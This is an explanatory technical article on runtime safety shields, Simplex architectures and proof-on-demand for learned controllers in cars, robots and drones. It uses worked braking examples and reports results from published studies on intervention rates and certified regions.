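# Shielding and proof-on-demand for learned controllers: enlarging the region of safe operation without intervention

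## What are a learned controller, a safety shield and a safe region?

Shielding allows a controller that nobody has proved safe to run a machine where a wrong command can do damage. A second component, the shield, checks what the controller is about to do and intervenes when the result could be harmful. Control engineers first built such arrangements to upgrade control software on a running system. Computer scientists who work on formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, later adapted the idea to machine learning. Shielding is attractive because the safety argument depends on the shield, which can be simple, rather than on the controller, which may be a large neural network.

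A shield reduces performance because it can allow only commands that have been proved harmless. These proofs tend to cover only some of the harmless commands, so the shield also blocks others that would have done no damage. One remedy is to prove more states safe. Engineers can do this before the machine runs, or the machine can do it during operation through proof-on-demand. In proof-on-demand, the machine tries to prove a state safe only when the controller is about to enter it, and stores the result.

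### The plant and its controller

In control engineering, the plant is the system being controlled, such as a car, a drone or a water tank. Its state at any moment is a set of numbers sufficient to predict how it will respond to commands. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. At fixed intervals, called control cycles, a controller reads the state and issues a command, such as an acceleration or a valve setting. The state s and the command a determine the next state, s′ = f(s, a), where f describes the physics of the plant. If wind or a slippery road makes the outcome uncertain, f instead gives a set of possible next states.

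A learned controller is a control rule derived from data, often a neural network, that nobody has proved safe. One of several ways to produce one is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to imitate recorded behaviour. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) shield a wheeled robot whose controller was trained this way.

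Much of the shielding literature assumes reinforcement learning instead. A program, the agent, tries out actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Over many trials it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. In control terms, the agent is the controller and the environment is the plant. Trial and error includes bad actions, which designers can penalize. But Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a penalty does not guarantee safety, because the agent may still choose an unsafe action even after it has stopped experimenting and takes only the actions it rates best.

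### Shields before and after the choice

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses a command. A pre-shield identifies which commands are safe in the current state, and the controller picks from those. A post-shield checks the command the controller has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) called these preemptive and post-posed shielding. The shorter names are now common, but they are not always used this way. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), a pre-shield operates during training and a post-shield operates after it.

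Pre-shielding and post-shielding can use the same calculation, in which case they permit exactly the same commands. They differ in how easily they fit a given controller. Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several popular algorithms do. A post-shield overwrites unsafe commands, so it also works with a finished controller that won't be retrained, and the controller needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent ranks its preferred actions and the shield executes the first safe one.

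Their example of a hot water tank shows what such a shield does. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. Their shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A level just above 93 is safe and would still be safe a second later, but an open valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing drains. That would take the level above 99, the highest their specification allows. Between the limits, the learned controller can set the valve freely, for example to find out which filling level uses the least energy.

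### The Simplex architecture

The second tradition starts with two controllers. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller, here the learned one, runs the plant as long as a simple, verified backup controller could still take over in time. Simplex papers also call the backup the baseline or high-assurance controller, and the learned one the advanced or high-performance controller. In each cycle, switching logic decides which controller's command reaches the plant. This is in effect a post-shield whose replacement commands always come from the backup.

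Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, sums up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. The fast program can still be used if a small verified component prevents it from altering the items, checks that its output is in order, and calls the slow program if the answer is wrong or late. In control, there may be no way to tell whether a command is "correct", so Sha judges the state that the command leads to. Even a poor command is allowed if the backup could still take over safely from that state.

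Some aircraft already use this principle. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a simpler backup in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. This backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

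Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues describe a control cycle in detail in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*. The learned controller and the backup controller each read the state and propose a command. The switching logic then computes the reachable set, which is every state the plant could be in at the end of the cycle if it carried out the learned controller's command. If an existing proof about the backup controller covers the whole set, the switching logic sends the learned controller's command to the plant. Otherwise it sends the backup's command, unless an attempt at a proof on demand succeeds first. Exact reachable sets can rarely be computed, so the software uses an over-approximation, which contains every state in the true set and usually others too. This errs on the side of safety, but it causes some needless interventions.

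Other tests need less computation. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) mentions simulating a single step, which is enough when the plant model has no uncertainty. Another option is to shrink the backup's region by a margin as wide as the largest change in state possible in one cycle, and to hand over to the backup whenever the state is outside the smaller region. No command can move the state from the smaller region to outside the backup's region within one cycle, so the switching logic only has to check the state. The drawback is that the backup takes over everywhere in the margin, even when the learned controller was about to brake.

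Phan and colleagues describe the traditional design as one in which the backup stays in control permanently after it takes over. They add a rule for returning control to the learned controller, for instance when it can run for the next several steps in simulation without triggering another takeover. Maderbacher and colleagues' scheme needs no separate rule because it tests the learned controller's command in every cycle.

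Some shields switch between two commands, some change the command only as much as safety requires, and others blend two commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), about a safety filter for the VISTA F-16 jet, describes a blend in which the pilot's or AI's command dominates far inside the safe set and the backup's takes over at its edge. Blending makes it less clear what counts as an intervention, which matters when comparing published figures.

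### A car and a wall

What the switching logic has to compute is easiest to see with one car on a straight road. The car is at distance d from a wall and moves towards it at speed v. The backup controller does one thing: it brakes at full power, with a deceleration of b. Stopping from speed v then takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the backup can save the car exactly when

v²/(2b) ≤ d.

A rover in Phan and colleagues' paper has the same rule. Suppose the car has v = 10 m/s, d = 18 m and b = 5 m/s², with a control cycle of 0.5 s. It would need 10 m to stop, so it has 8 m to spare. The learned controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s².

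The shield calculates the result of this command. After half a second, the speed is 10 + 2 × 0.5 = 11 m/s. The car has covered 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 m, which leaves 12.75 m to the wall. Stopping from 11 m/s takes 121/10 = 12.1 m. This is less than the remaining distance, so the shield allows the command even though the car is speeding up towards the wall.

A proposed acceleration of 3 m/s² would have failed the check, because it leads to a speed of 11.5 m/s with 12.625 m left, and stopping would take 13.225 m. The highest acceleration that passes is about 2.5 m/s². A pre-shield would restrict the learned controller to accelerations up to that limit. A post-shield would replace the 3 m/s² after the controller proposed it, using full braking in a Simplex design or a value close to 2.5 m/s² in a design that changes the proposal as little as possible.

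Suppose the learned controller's first command is carried out and it then commands 2 m/s² again. That would put the car at 12 m/s, 7 m from the wall. If it then held its speed for another half-second, it would still not have collided, with 1 m to go. A shield that checked only whether the car hits the wall during the coming cycle would pass both commands. Yet at 12 m/s the car needs 14.4 m to stop, so with 7 m left it hits the wall at about 8.6 m/s even with the brakes fully on. The collision became unavoidable a full second before that shield would have detected a problem. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff. The shield has to keep the car out of every state from which it can no longer avoid going over the edge.

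### Which states are safe

The example contains all the sets on which a Simplex shield depends. The table below shows how Maderbacher and colleagues divide the plant's possible states. Its last column assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² but that the engineers, to be careful, did their proof for brakes that deliver only 4 m/s².

| Set | Meaning | The car at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | The system has already violated the safety requirement | It has hit the wall |
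| Non-recoverable | No violation yet, but the backup controller cannot rule one out | Less than 10 m from the wall |
| Recoverable, not yet known | The backup controller would keep the system safe for ever, but no proof exists | From 10 m up to 12.5 m |
| Known recoverable | A proof exists | 12.5 m or more |

The last two rows together make up the recoverable region. This term is also used in different ways. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the work, uses "recoverable region" only for the part with a proof.

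A shield can use only the known part of the safe region. Under the cautious proof, the acceleration of 2 m/s² that was harmless in the earlier example fails the test, because a car that brakes at 4 m/s² would need 15.1 m to stop from 11 m/s and has only 12.75 m. The shield therefore overrides a command that it could safely have allowed. This gap between what is safe and what the shield permits is called conservatism.

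A safe region is a set of states that must contain no unsafe state and must be invariant under the backup controller, meaning that a plant that starts inside the set never leaves it while the backup is running. Maderbacher and colleagues write these conditions as S ∩ S_bad = ∅ and reach∞(S) ⊆ S, where reach∞(S) is the set of states the plant can reach from S in unlimited time.

The proof of invariance for the car uses the spare distance, d − v²/(2b). Under full braking, d and the stopping distance v²/(2b) both shrink at the rate v, so the spare distance stays constant until the car stops. For example, at 11 m/s and 12.75 m, the car has 0.65 m to spare. After half a second of braking, it is at 8.5 m/s and 7.875 m and needs 7.225 m to stop, so it still has 0.65 m to spare.

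The safety argument is by induction. The plant starts in the region. In each cycle, either the shield has checked that the learned controller's command leads to another state in the region, or the backup takes over and the proof guarantees that its command keeps the plant there. The plant is therefore in the region at the end of every cycle. Without invariance the induction fails, because the backup might steer the plant into a state from which nobody has shown that it can continue safely. A violation could also occur between two checks, so Maderbacher and colleagues build the model to keep any violation on record until the next check.

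Invariance can also be defined without reference to a particular backup. In work that grew out of formal verification, the shield is computed from a game between the controller and a worst-case environment. Könighofer and colleagues describe the calculation for a drone moving on a grid, where wind can push it off course. The algorithm starts with a list of unsafe cells, those containing buildings. It then adds every cell from which, whatever the drone does, the wind could carry it into a listed cell, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The remaining cells form the winning region. From each of them, at least one command keeps the drone in the region at the next step, whatever the wind does.

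The winning region is the largest region that any backup controller could protect, and a Simplex shield normally works with a smaller one. If the car's backup braked at 3 m/s² although the brakes could manage 5 m/s², the shield would have to reject even the first acceleration in the example, because stopping from 11 m/s would take just over 20 m. "Non-recoverable" therefore means that this backup cannot save the system, though a better one might.

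Robotics papers often use a related concept, the region of attraction, which is the set of states from which a controller brings the system to a target, such as the path a robot should follow. Jäger and colleagues let their learned controller drive as long as the robot stays within a region of attraction of the backup controller. Because the robot could still hit an obstacle on its way back to the target, they also require the errors in position and heading to stay within safe limits.

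### Three meanings of operating without an active shield

Enlarging the known recoverable region gives the learned controller more room to act "without the shield". That phrase can mean different things, each requiring a proof about a different object.

Operation without intervention usually means that the shield checks every command and overrides none. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) calls the states where this happens the filter-inactive set, and Könighofer and colleagues write that an agent which attempts only safe actions "acts as if there is no shield". The usual measure is the intervention rate, the share of control cycles in which the shield changes the command. In a Simplex design, operating this way requires a proof only about the backup controller. The learned controller can be anything, and engineers can replace it without redoing the proof. An allowed command is therefore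 no evidence that the learned controller is safe. In the car example, the shield correctly allowed the first acceleration, but the same controller would have hit the wall without the shield.

The phrase can also mean that the shield does not run in certain states, for instance to save computing time. Individual commands are then not checked, so someone must have proved beforehand that the learned controller's commands in those states meet the safety requirement. The states covered by such a proof make up the learned controller's certified region. If the plant can leave that region, the proof must also show that the backup can still take over from the state the plant enters, and a simple test of the state must keep running so that the shield is switched back on in time. The learned controller needs no proof in states where no command can take the plant out of the recoverable region within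 one cycle. For example, if the car's engine can manage at most 3 m/s², this is true at 10 m/s when the car is 18.6 m or more from the wall. The proof about the backup and the limit on the engine are enough there, although the test of the state must still run in every cycle.

Finally, the system may have no shield. Guaranteeing safety then requires proving that the learned controller keeps the plant safe for all time from every possible starting state. The natural way to prove this is to find a set that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that is invariant under the learned controller. A proof about a backup controller does not help, because there is no backup, and retraining the network means proving the result again. Training under a shield does not replace the proof. Alshiekh and colleagues consider agents that are punished for each unsafe choice and agents that receive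 the reward of the action the post-shield substituted, and conclude that in both cases the shield must stay on after training.

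## Why does a shield intervene when it need not?

In the car example, a cautious estimate of the brakes made the shield override a harmless command. Shields on real machines usually intervene needlessly for several such reasons at once, and these compound. For example, an uncertain parameter enlarges the reachable set, which is then less likely to fit inside a region that is already too small.

### Reachable sets that grow in the calculation

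Software usually over-approximates a reachable set with a simple shape, often a box with sides parallel to the axes, and computes the next step from that box. That step carries the box's extra states forward and adds more, which is called the wrapping effect. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) explains that the computed set can grow exponentially with the number of steps while the exact set stays small.

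A box drawn around the possible states can grow even when the true set of states does not, as happens with a weight on a frictionless spring. In a plot of position against velocity, in suitable units, the weight's state moves round a circle, and a square of possible starting states turns with it without growing. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) shows that an upright box enclosing a square turned by an angle θ must be wider than the square by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ|. At 45 degrees the factor is √2. If the software draws a new box after every 45 degrees, each new box encloses the previous one after it has turned, so the side doubles every two steps. After eight steps the true set has made one full turn and is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. A square 0.1 wide, centred on position 1, would become a box that stretches from 0.2 to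 1.8.

Smaller steps make things worse. With a new box after every degree, the same full turn lengthens the side about 480-fold.

The wrapping effect adds little error for a shield that looks one control cycle ahead, but much more for the proof about the backup controller, which has to follow the plant for several seconds until it recovers. Engineers therefore use shapes that can tilt or bend with the set. One is the zonotope, a many-sided shape built by adding up line segments. The number of segments grows during the calculation, so the software has to discard some, and *RAZeR* (2026) shows that repeatedly simplifying zonotopes to boxes brings the wrapping effect back. Other methods enclose the set between planes in directions chosen beforehand. *Automatic Dynamic Parallelotope Bundles for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) reports that badly chosen directions increase the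 error and that even experts may not know which to choose. Jäger and colleagues use Taylor models, which describe the curved set with a polynomial and a small error interval. They note that methods this precise are typically too slow to run during operation.

### Cautious figures and coarse regions

Even if its calculation is exact, a shield can intervene needlessly when its assumptions are too cautious. When the car is moving at 10 m/s and is 18 m from the wall, the highest acceleration the shield allows drops from about 2.5 m/s² to less than 0.4 m/s² if the engineers assume the brakes can slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of 5 m/s².

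Pessimistic assumptions about the surroundings can also make a shield intervene needlessly. In one demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues computed a shield for a delivery drone by assuming that a second drone was trying to hit it. They concede that this worst-case approach, which treats improbable and likely events alike, "may be overly conservative".

The shape in which a shield stores the safe region can also make it intervene needlessly. The car's true region has a curved edge, d = v²/(2b). Suppose the engineers use a straight edge instead, by requiring the car to stay at least a fixed number of seconds from the wall at its current speed. For speeds up to 10 m/s and brakes of 5 m/s², the smallest number that gives an invariant region is two seconds. The car then needs 20 m at 10 m/s, where 10 m would do, and 10 m at 5 m/s, where 2.5 m would do. Robotics papers often use ellipsoids, which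 are easy to check but always symmetric and convex, so they fit a lopsided region badly.

The certified region also shrinks when one certificate has to cover all operating conditions. Many stability proofs rest on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always decreases while the backup is in control. Jäger and colleagues point out that requiring a single such function for every parameter value forces a worst-case estimate. Their path-following robot has no single worst condition, because the backup can recover from some states on a sharp left-hand bend that it cannot handle on a right-hand bend, and vice versa. A region valid for both bends contains only the states recoverable on both, although the robot is never on both at once.

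### Backups that limit the learned controller

The recoverable region also depends on what the backup can do. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built a shield for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path. Their backup steers towards a point on the path 1 m ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s, half the robot's top speed. They simulated it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. From some states the robot stayed within the limit and its swings across the path were getting smaller, but it did not settle in time. The nearest of these states set the boundary of the whole region. The largest deviation inside the region was 0.681 m. The team then subtracted 0.05 m, the furthest the robot can travel in one control cycle, so the shield intervenes well before the robot is 1 m from the path.

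Even with a good backup, the usual test can be needlessly strict because it checks whether the backup would work, not whether the learned controller would lead to an unsafe state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* simulates a car driving in a clear highway lane. Its backup manoeuvre is to cross the neighbouring lane, which contains a moving obstacle, into an empty lane beyond. Model predictive shielding checks whether the backup would still succeed after one more cycle under the main controller. If not, it starts the backup immediately, so the car changes lanes although it could safely have stayed where it was. A method called gatekeeper also tests later handover times. It finds that the car can stay in its lane for now and change lanes later if necessary, so it does not intervene.

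### Control barrier functions: correcting one step at a time

Many shields do not switch to a backup at all. These safety filters replace the proposed command with the closest one that passes a safety condition. The condition often comes from a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard requirement, which for an h that does not change with time is

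dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The state may approach the edge of the region, but ever more slowly, and at the edge h may not fall any further. For h to qualify, some available command must satisfy the condition at every state in the region.

For the car, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/(2b). At an acceleration of a, the distance shrinks at the rate v while the stopping distance grows at the rate va/b. If α(h) = γh, with γ a constant that the engineers choose, the condition becomes

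a ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

At 10 m/s and 18 m from the wall, with b = 5 m/s², h is 8 m. If γ is 1 per second, the filter requires the car to brake at 1 m/s² or more, although it could safely accelerate. If γ is 2 per second, the filter allows the car to accelerate at up to 3 m/s², but after half a second at that rate the car has 0.6 m less than it needs to stop. The mathematics assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, whereas a digital filter holds each command for a whole cycle. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) makes the general point that the filter certifies only the instant at which it computes the command.

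If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the closest permitted command is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The solution is the smallest change at the current moment, regardless of its later effects. Garg and colleagues call such commands pointwise optimal, or myopic. The smallest change also isn't always the safest. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) found in tests that minimal corrections can keep the robot's load close to the hazard. They left considerably more residual risk than a retreat did, with no measurable gain in completed tasks.

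Sometimes no permitted command exists. Suppose h was built for brakes that can deliver 8 m/s², but the car's can deliver only 5. At the edge of the region, the filter would require a deceleration the car cannot achieve. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test for filters with one safety condition and separate limits on each actuator. The test sets every actuator to whichever limit helps most; if the condition still fails, no command can satisfy it. General-purpose solvers stop when successive estimates barely change, so a failure may mean that no safe command exists or that the solver has not found one. The method of Autenrieb and colleagues avoids this ambiguity and finishes in at most n passes for n actuators, provided the proposed command respects the limits. They stress that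 a solution now does not guarantee one at later steps. That depends on h, and finding a valid h for a complicated plant with limited actuators is hard.

### What needless interventions cost

The most obvious drawback of intervening is lost performance. In Jäger and colleagues' 2025 study, a delivery robot's learned controller averaged 0.730 m/s alone on a square track but strayed up to 1.375 m from the path. With the shield, it stayed within 0.708 m but averaged 0.492 m/s, almost the same as the backup controller alone (0.490 m/s). On a gently curving track, the shield barely reduced performance. Part of the loss on the square track comes from the slow backup. A more elaborate conventional controller averaged 0.949 m/s on the same track and deviated by at most 0.734 m, though the team had not analysed its region of safe operation.

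Unnecessary intervention also increases when the backup controller keeps control for a long time after a takeover. The team made it keep control for at least 12.45 s each time, the longest recovery time in their simulations, even if the robot recovered sooner.

Such minimum stays prevent chattering, a rapid alternation between the learned controller's commands and the shield's. The learned controller drives the plant toward the boundary, the shield pushes it back, and the cycle repeats. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) measured this on a small drone. The filter searches in every cycle for a sequence of commands that leads to a known safe set, rather than using a barrier function. With the standard version, which minimizes only the next correction, the drone swung back and forth by an average of 16.3 cm near the boundary, and its commands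 changed almost 12 times as fast as without a filter. Chattering can also undermine the guarantee, because the measured bounds on the model's error may not hold for such rapid changes. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) notes that chattering on ground vehicles and walking robots can wear out gearboxes, generate heat and make the structure resonate.

The shield also uses computing time in every cycle, even when it changes nothing. For a filter on a remotely operated humanoid robot, *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports about 0.5 ms for the quadratic program. Filtering and sending the command took 5.5 to 5.7 ms. The complete control loop, nominally 20 ms, took about 9 ms on average but up to 36.8 ms. Filters that are large neural networks leave less spare time in the cycle. One in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) needs about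 43 ms of a 50 ms cycle, and a variant that stays closer to the proposed command needs more than four times the full cycle.

### How to compare shields

Researchers compare shields mainly by five measures:

- the intervention rate
- the share of time under the learned controller
- the volume of the certified region, meaning the part of the state space that a proof covers
- the computing overhead, which is the time the shield adds to each cycle
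- the task reward, or a substitute such as speed or the number of goals reached.

A filter can intervene rarely and still control the plant roughly. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made their filter minimize the predicted corrections over ten steps instead of one, it made 194 corrections in 497 steps, up from 76. But because it intervened earlier and more gently, the commands changed 80% less abruptly and the swings shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. The intervention rate also depends on where the plant operates. The humanoid robot's filter changed 8.45% of commands in one arrangement of the equipment and 26.78% in another, partly because the robot spent different amounts of time near the boundary.

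The share of time under the learned controller accounts for how long takeovers last, which a count of takeovers does not. A single takeover of the delivery robot lasts at least 249 control cycles. But this measure does not show whether the time under the learned controller was useful. The simulations in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* illustrate this, though they used conventional controllers in place of the learned one. In the hallway task, a robot had to reach a goal while a faster obstacle, as wide as the corridor, repeatedly swept through. The backup controller retreated into a side pocket.

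| Method | Hallway: time under main controller | Hallway: goal reached | Hallway: computing time | Highway: time under main controller | Highway: computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function built from the backup | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |

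All three methods reached the goal on the highway. In the hallway, model predictive shielding left the main controller in charge for more than half the time, but the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached the goal. This method also took the least computing time of the three in the table, so a comparison based only on computing time would have favoured a method that failed the task. A version of gatekeeper that tests the handover times in parallel needed only 1.30 ms. For a real-time system, the longest delay matters more than the average. The switching logic in Jäger and colleagues' 2026 study took 0.028 ms on average but 4.13 ms at worst.

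The volume of a certified region can be misleading because it includes states the plant may never visit and doesn't measure what happens after a takeover. In the same study, a backup set to 1.5 m/s had a smaller certified region than one set to 1 m/s (664 cells versus 752), but it brought the simulated robot back sooner, in 2.3 s on average instead of 2.8 s.

Task reward is an indirect measure of unnecessary intervention because it depends on what the task rewards. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports a 51% higher success rate for its filter than for one based on a barrier function, but the learned policy often needed a few seconds to recover, which lengthened the average task. A more direct measure is the number of safe actions that a filter blocks, which requires knowing which actions were safe. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*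 (2026), the filter that blocked fewer safe actions let a planner reach as many goals as it did without any filter. However, more episodes ended with the robot touching a wall than under the other filters, so this count has to be reported alongside the number of violations.

### A better proof or a looser assumption

Engineers can improve every measure of permissiveness just by assuming more, but that differs from proving more, as the car example shows. Suppose they keep the cautious assumption that the brakes can deliver 4 m/s² and use a test that looks only at the car's state. The test must allow for the worst command the engine can carry out, say an acceleration of 3 m/s². At 10 m/s, the backup therefore takes over whenever the wall is less than 21.9 m away. At 18 m, it brakes even if the learned controller only commands a constant speed. If the shield checks that command instead, it can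 allow it, because the car will have 13 m left afterwards and need 12.5 m to stop. This better proof gives the car more freedom, and the guarantee still covers brakes as weak as 4 m/s².

If the engineers instead assume a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² rather than 4 m/s², the shield also allows the acceleration of 2 m/s². But if the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car will hit the wall at about 4.4 m/s. No proof that assumes 4 m/s² can show that this command is safe, because with such brakes it is unsafe. To justify allowing it, the engineers need evidence about the brakes, such as measurements that narrow the range of possible decelerations.

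A published gain can have more than one source. Gatekeeper uses the same backup and model as model predictive shielding, and it provably accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts. Its proof is better but relies on the model for longer, up to 22 s ahead in the hallway compared with about 12 s for model predictive shielding. Könighofer and colleagues, by contrast, changed the safety requirement. In their second demonstration, wind could push the drone off course, and they computed shields that limit the risk of collision within 20 steps to 0, 3 or 5%. With either non-zero limit, the drone learned to fly between the buildings instead of around them and earned a higher reward, but it had more collisions during training than with the zero-risk shield.

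An assumption can also be loosened by accident. In 4,000 simulations using the same equations as the proof, Jäger and colleagues' robot never strayed more than 1 m from its path when the shield predicted one control cycle ahead. With the same check, the physical robot strayed 5.4 to 11.4 m, depending on the backup and the bend. Only predicting 15 cycles ahead kept it within the limit in every configuration they tried, which makes the shield take over earlier.

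## How well has proof-on-demand worked, and what happens when a proof fails?

Maderbacher and colleagues tested proof-on-demand on a simulated racing car. Most of the proofs their program attempted succeeded, and the car needed far fewer new proofs after the first lap. But each proof took up to a second, which is too long for most control cycles.

### The racing car

The simulated car is a point with a position, a heading and a speed, and it can change speed instantly. The heading makes the equations non-linear, because the car moves at v cos θ along one axis and v sin θ along the other. To use a tool for linear systems, the team divided the circle into 36 sectors of 10 degrees and replaced every heading in a sector with the middle one. The sine and cosine are then constant within each sector. The car can turn by one sector per control cycle.

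This simplification weakens the guarantee for a real car. A car whose heading is 5 degrees off the middle of the sector drifts about 0.87 m sideways for every 10 m it travels, and the equations omit this drift.

The car must stay on the track. It may drive onto the curbs, the outer 10% of the road on either side, but must leave them within 2 time units. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the car's position, its direction and how long it has been on the curb. The model includes a clock that starts when the car enters the curb, and running out of time counts as an unsafe state. As far as Maderbacher and colleagues know, earlier Simplex designs could not enforce such deadlines.

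The backup controller steers the car to the centre line of the current stretch of road, turns it parallel to the road and stops it. A stationary car stays where it is, so the program can quickly prove that it will be safe for ever. But each proof adds little to the known region, because the car soon stops.

The main controller was a pure-pursuit tracker, a conventional program rather than a learned network, which steers along an arc towards a point further along a given path. The team gave it two sets of waypoints. One followed the middle of the road, and the other followed a calculated racing line, which takes bends less sharply and runs very close to the edge of the track.

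Because the experiment used a conventional tracker, it provides limited evidence about performance with a learned controller. A tracker that follows the same waypoints passes through almost the same states on every lap, so the car can reuse stored proofs. A network that is still learning, or that chooses some commands at random, might keep entering new states. The guarantee does not depend on the tracker, because the proofs concern only the backup controller.

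The team's other experiment, with two connected water tanks, gives some evidence about less regular controllers. One controller left the inflow off in 90% of cycles and chose a random rate in the rest. The need for new proofs still levelled off, which the team attributes to the limited range of the random choices. However, this plant has only two water levels to track, so it can enter far fewer kinds of new state than a more complex machine.

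A shield can also look more reliable than it is if it is tested only with a tracker. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, shielded a simulated model racing car by computing its reachable set in every cycle. The shield prevented every collision when a pure-pursuit tracker was driving, but when a neural network trained to imitate that tracker was driving, the car crashed in up to four out of five runs in some settings. Nobody had verified the backup controller, so the crashes do not contradict the principle that a proved backup works with any main controller.

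### How many proofs the car needed

The team used a straight-segment version of the Spielberg Formula 1 track in Austria. Before the car set off, the program computed a known region that covered the centre of the whole track. The car needed many proofs in the first lap, and the number then settled at about 40 per lap. In a related run, the car completed 7.5 laps in 15,000 control cycles, or 2,000 per lap. At that rate, about 2% of cycles in the later laps needed a new proof.

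In 2025, Maderbacher and colleagues added a version of the Silverstone track and found the same pattern over ten laps. On both tracks, following the racing line tended to require more proofs than driving in the middle of the road, because it took the car further from the centre.

The number of proofs did not fall to zero because the car never finished a lap exactly where it had started, so it entered slightly different states each time. The team expects the number to reach zero in the long run, but ten laps were too few to show this. Some interventions would remain even then, because on the racing line the car sometimes came so close to the edge that the proof failed and the backup had to steer it away.

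The study counts proofs and interventions but gives no lap times, so it does not show how much faster proof-on-demand made the car. It also gives no count of interventions for the same laps with proof-on-demand switched off.

### How large a box to test

A proof about a single state would be of little use later, because the car hardly ever returns to exactly that state. The program therefore enlarges the states it is testing by a fixed amount in every dimension, forming a box. If the proof succeeds, the program adds the whole box to the known region, along with the states the backup takes the car through afterwards.

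The proof must hold for the worst state in the box. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 11 m from a wall, and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10 m to stop, so it is safe. If the box extends 0.25 m and 0.25 m/s in each direction, the worst state is 10.25 m/s at 10.75 m from the wall. Stopping from there takes 10.5 m, so the proof succeeds. If the box extends 1 m and 1 m/s instead, the worst state is 11 m/s at 10 m from the wall. Stopping from there takes 12.1 m, so the proof fails and the shield brakes even though the real car is safe.

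Maderbacher and colleagues measured this effect on the racing car over 15,000 cycles, this time without computing a known region beforehand. In their program, the backup takes over only when a proof fails, so the number of interventions equals the number of failed proofs. The last column of the table follows from this.

| Enlargement of the box | Successful proofs | Backup interventions | Share of proofs that failed |
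|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 | 14% |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 | 25% |

Larger boxes reduce computation because each successful proof covers more of the states the car will visit later, but they also cause more needless interventions. The first increase, from 0.25 to 0.5, cut the number of successful proofs by 55% and raised interventions by only 15%. Going from 0.75 to 1.0 cut successful proofs by 29% but raised interventions by 42%. If the box is very large, the car may stop, because the program can no longer prove the proposed commands safe and the backup completes its manoeuvre.

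The best box size depends on how close to the edge the main controller drives and on whether computing time or interventions matter more. The published algorithm tries only one size. It could try a smaller box after a failure, which would have allowed the safe command in the wall example but would have required a second proof.

### What the computing times mean for a real control cycle

On a standard desktop computer, the program took about 20 minutes to compute the initial region, which it does before operation begins. A proof on demand took less than a second, and checking a command against the stored region took about 10 ms. Musau and colleagues' model car has a control cycle of 50 ms, so the check would use a fifth of a cycle, but a proof that took a full second would last 20 cycles. In that second, a full-sized car travelling at 30 m/s would cover 30 m.

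Unlike a simulation, a real car cannot wait for a proof to finish. For machines without enough computing power, Maderbacher and colleagues suggest letting the backup take over immediately and completing the proof in the background or after the run. The proof then helps the main controller only the next time it approaches the same states.

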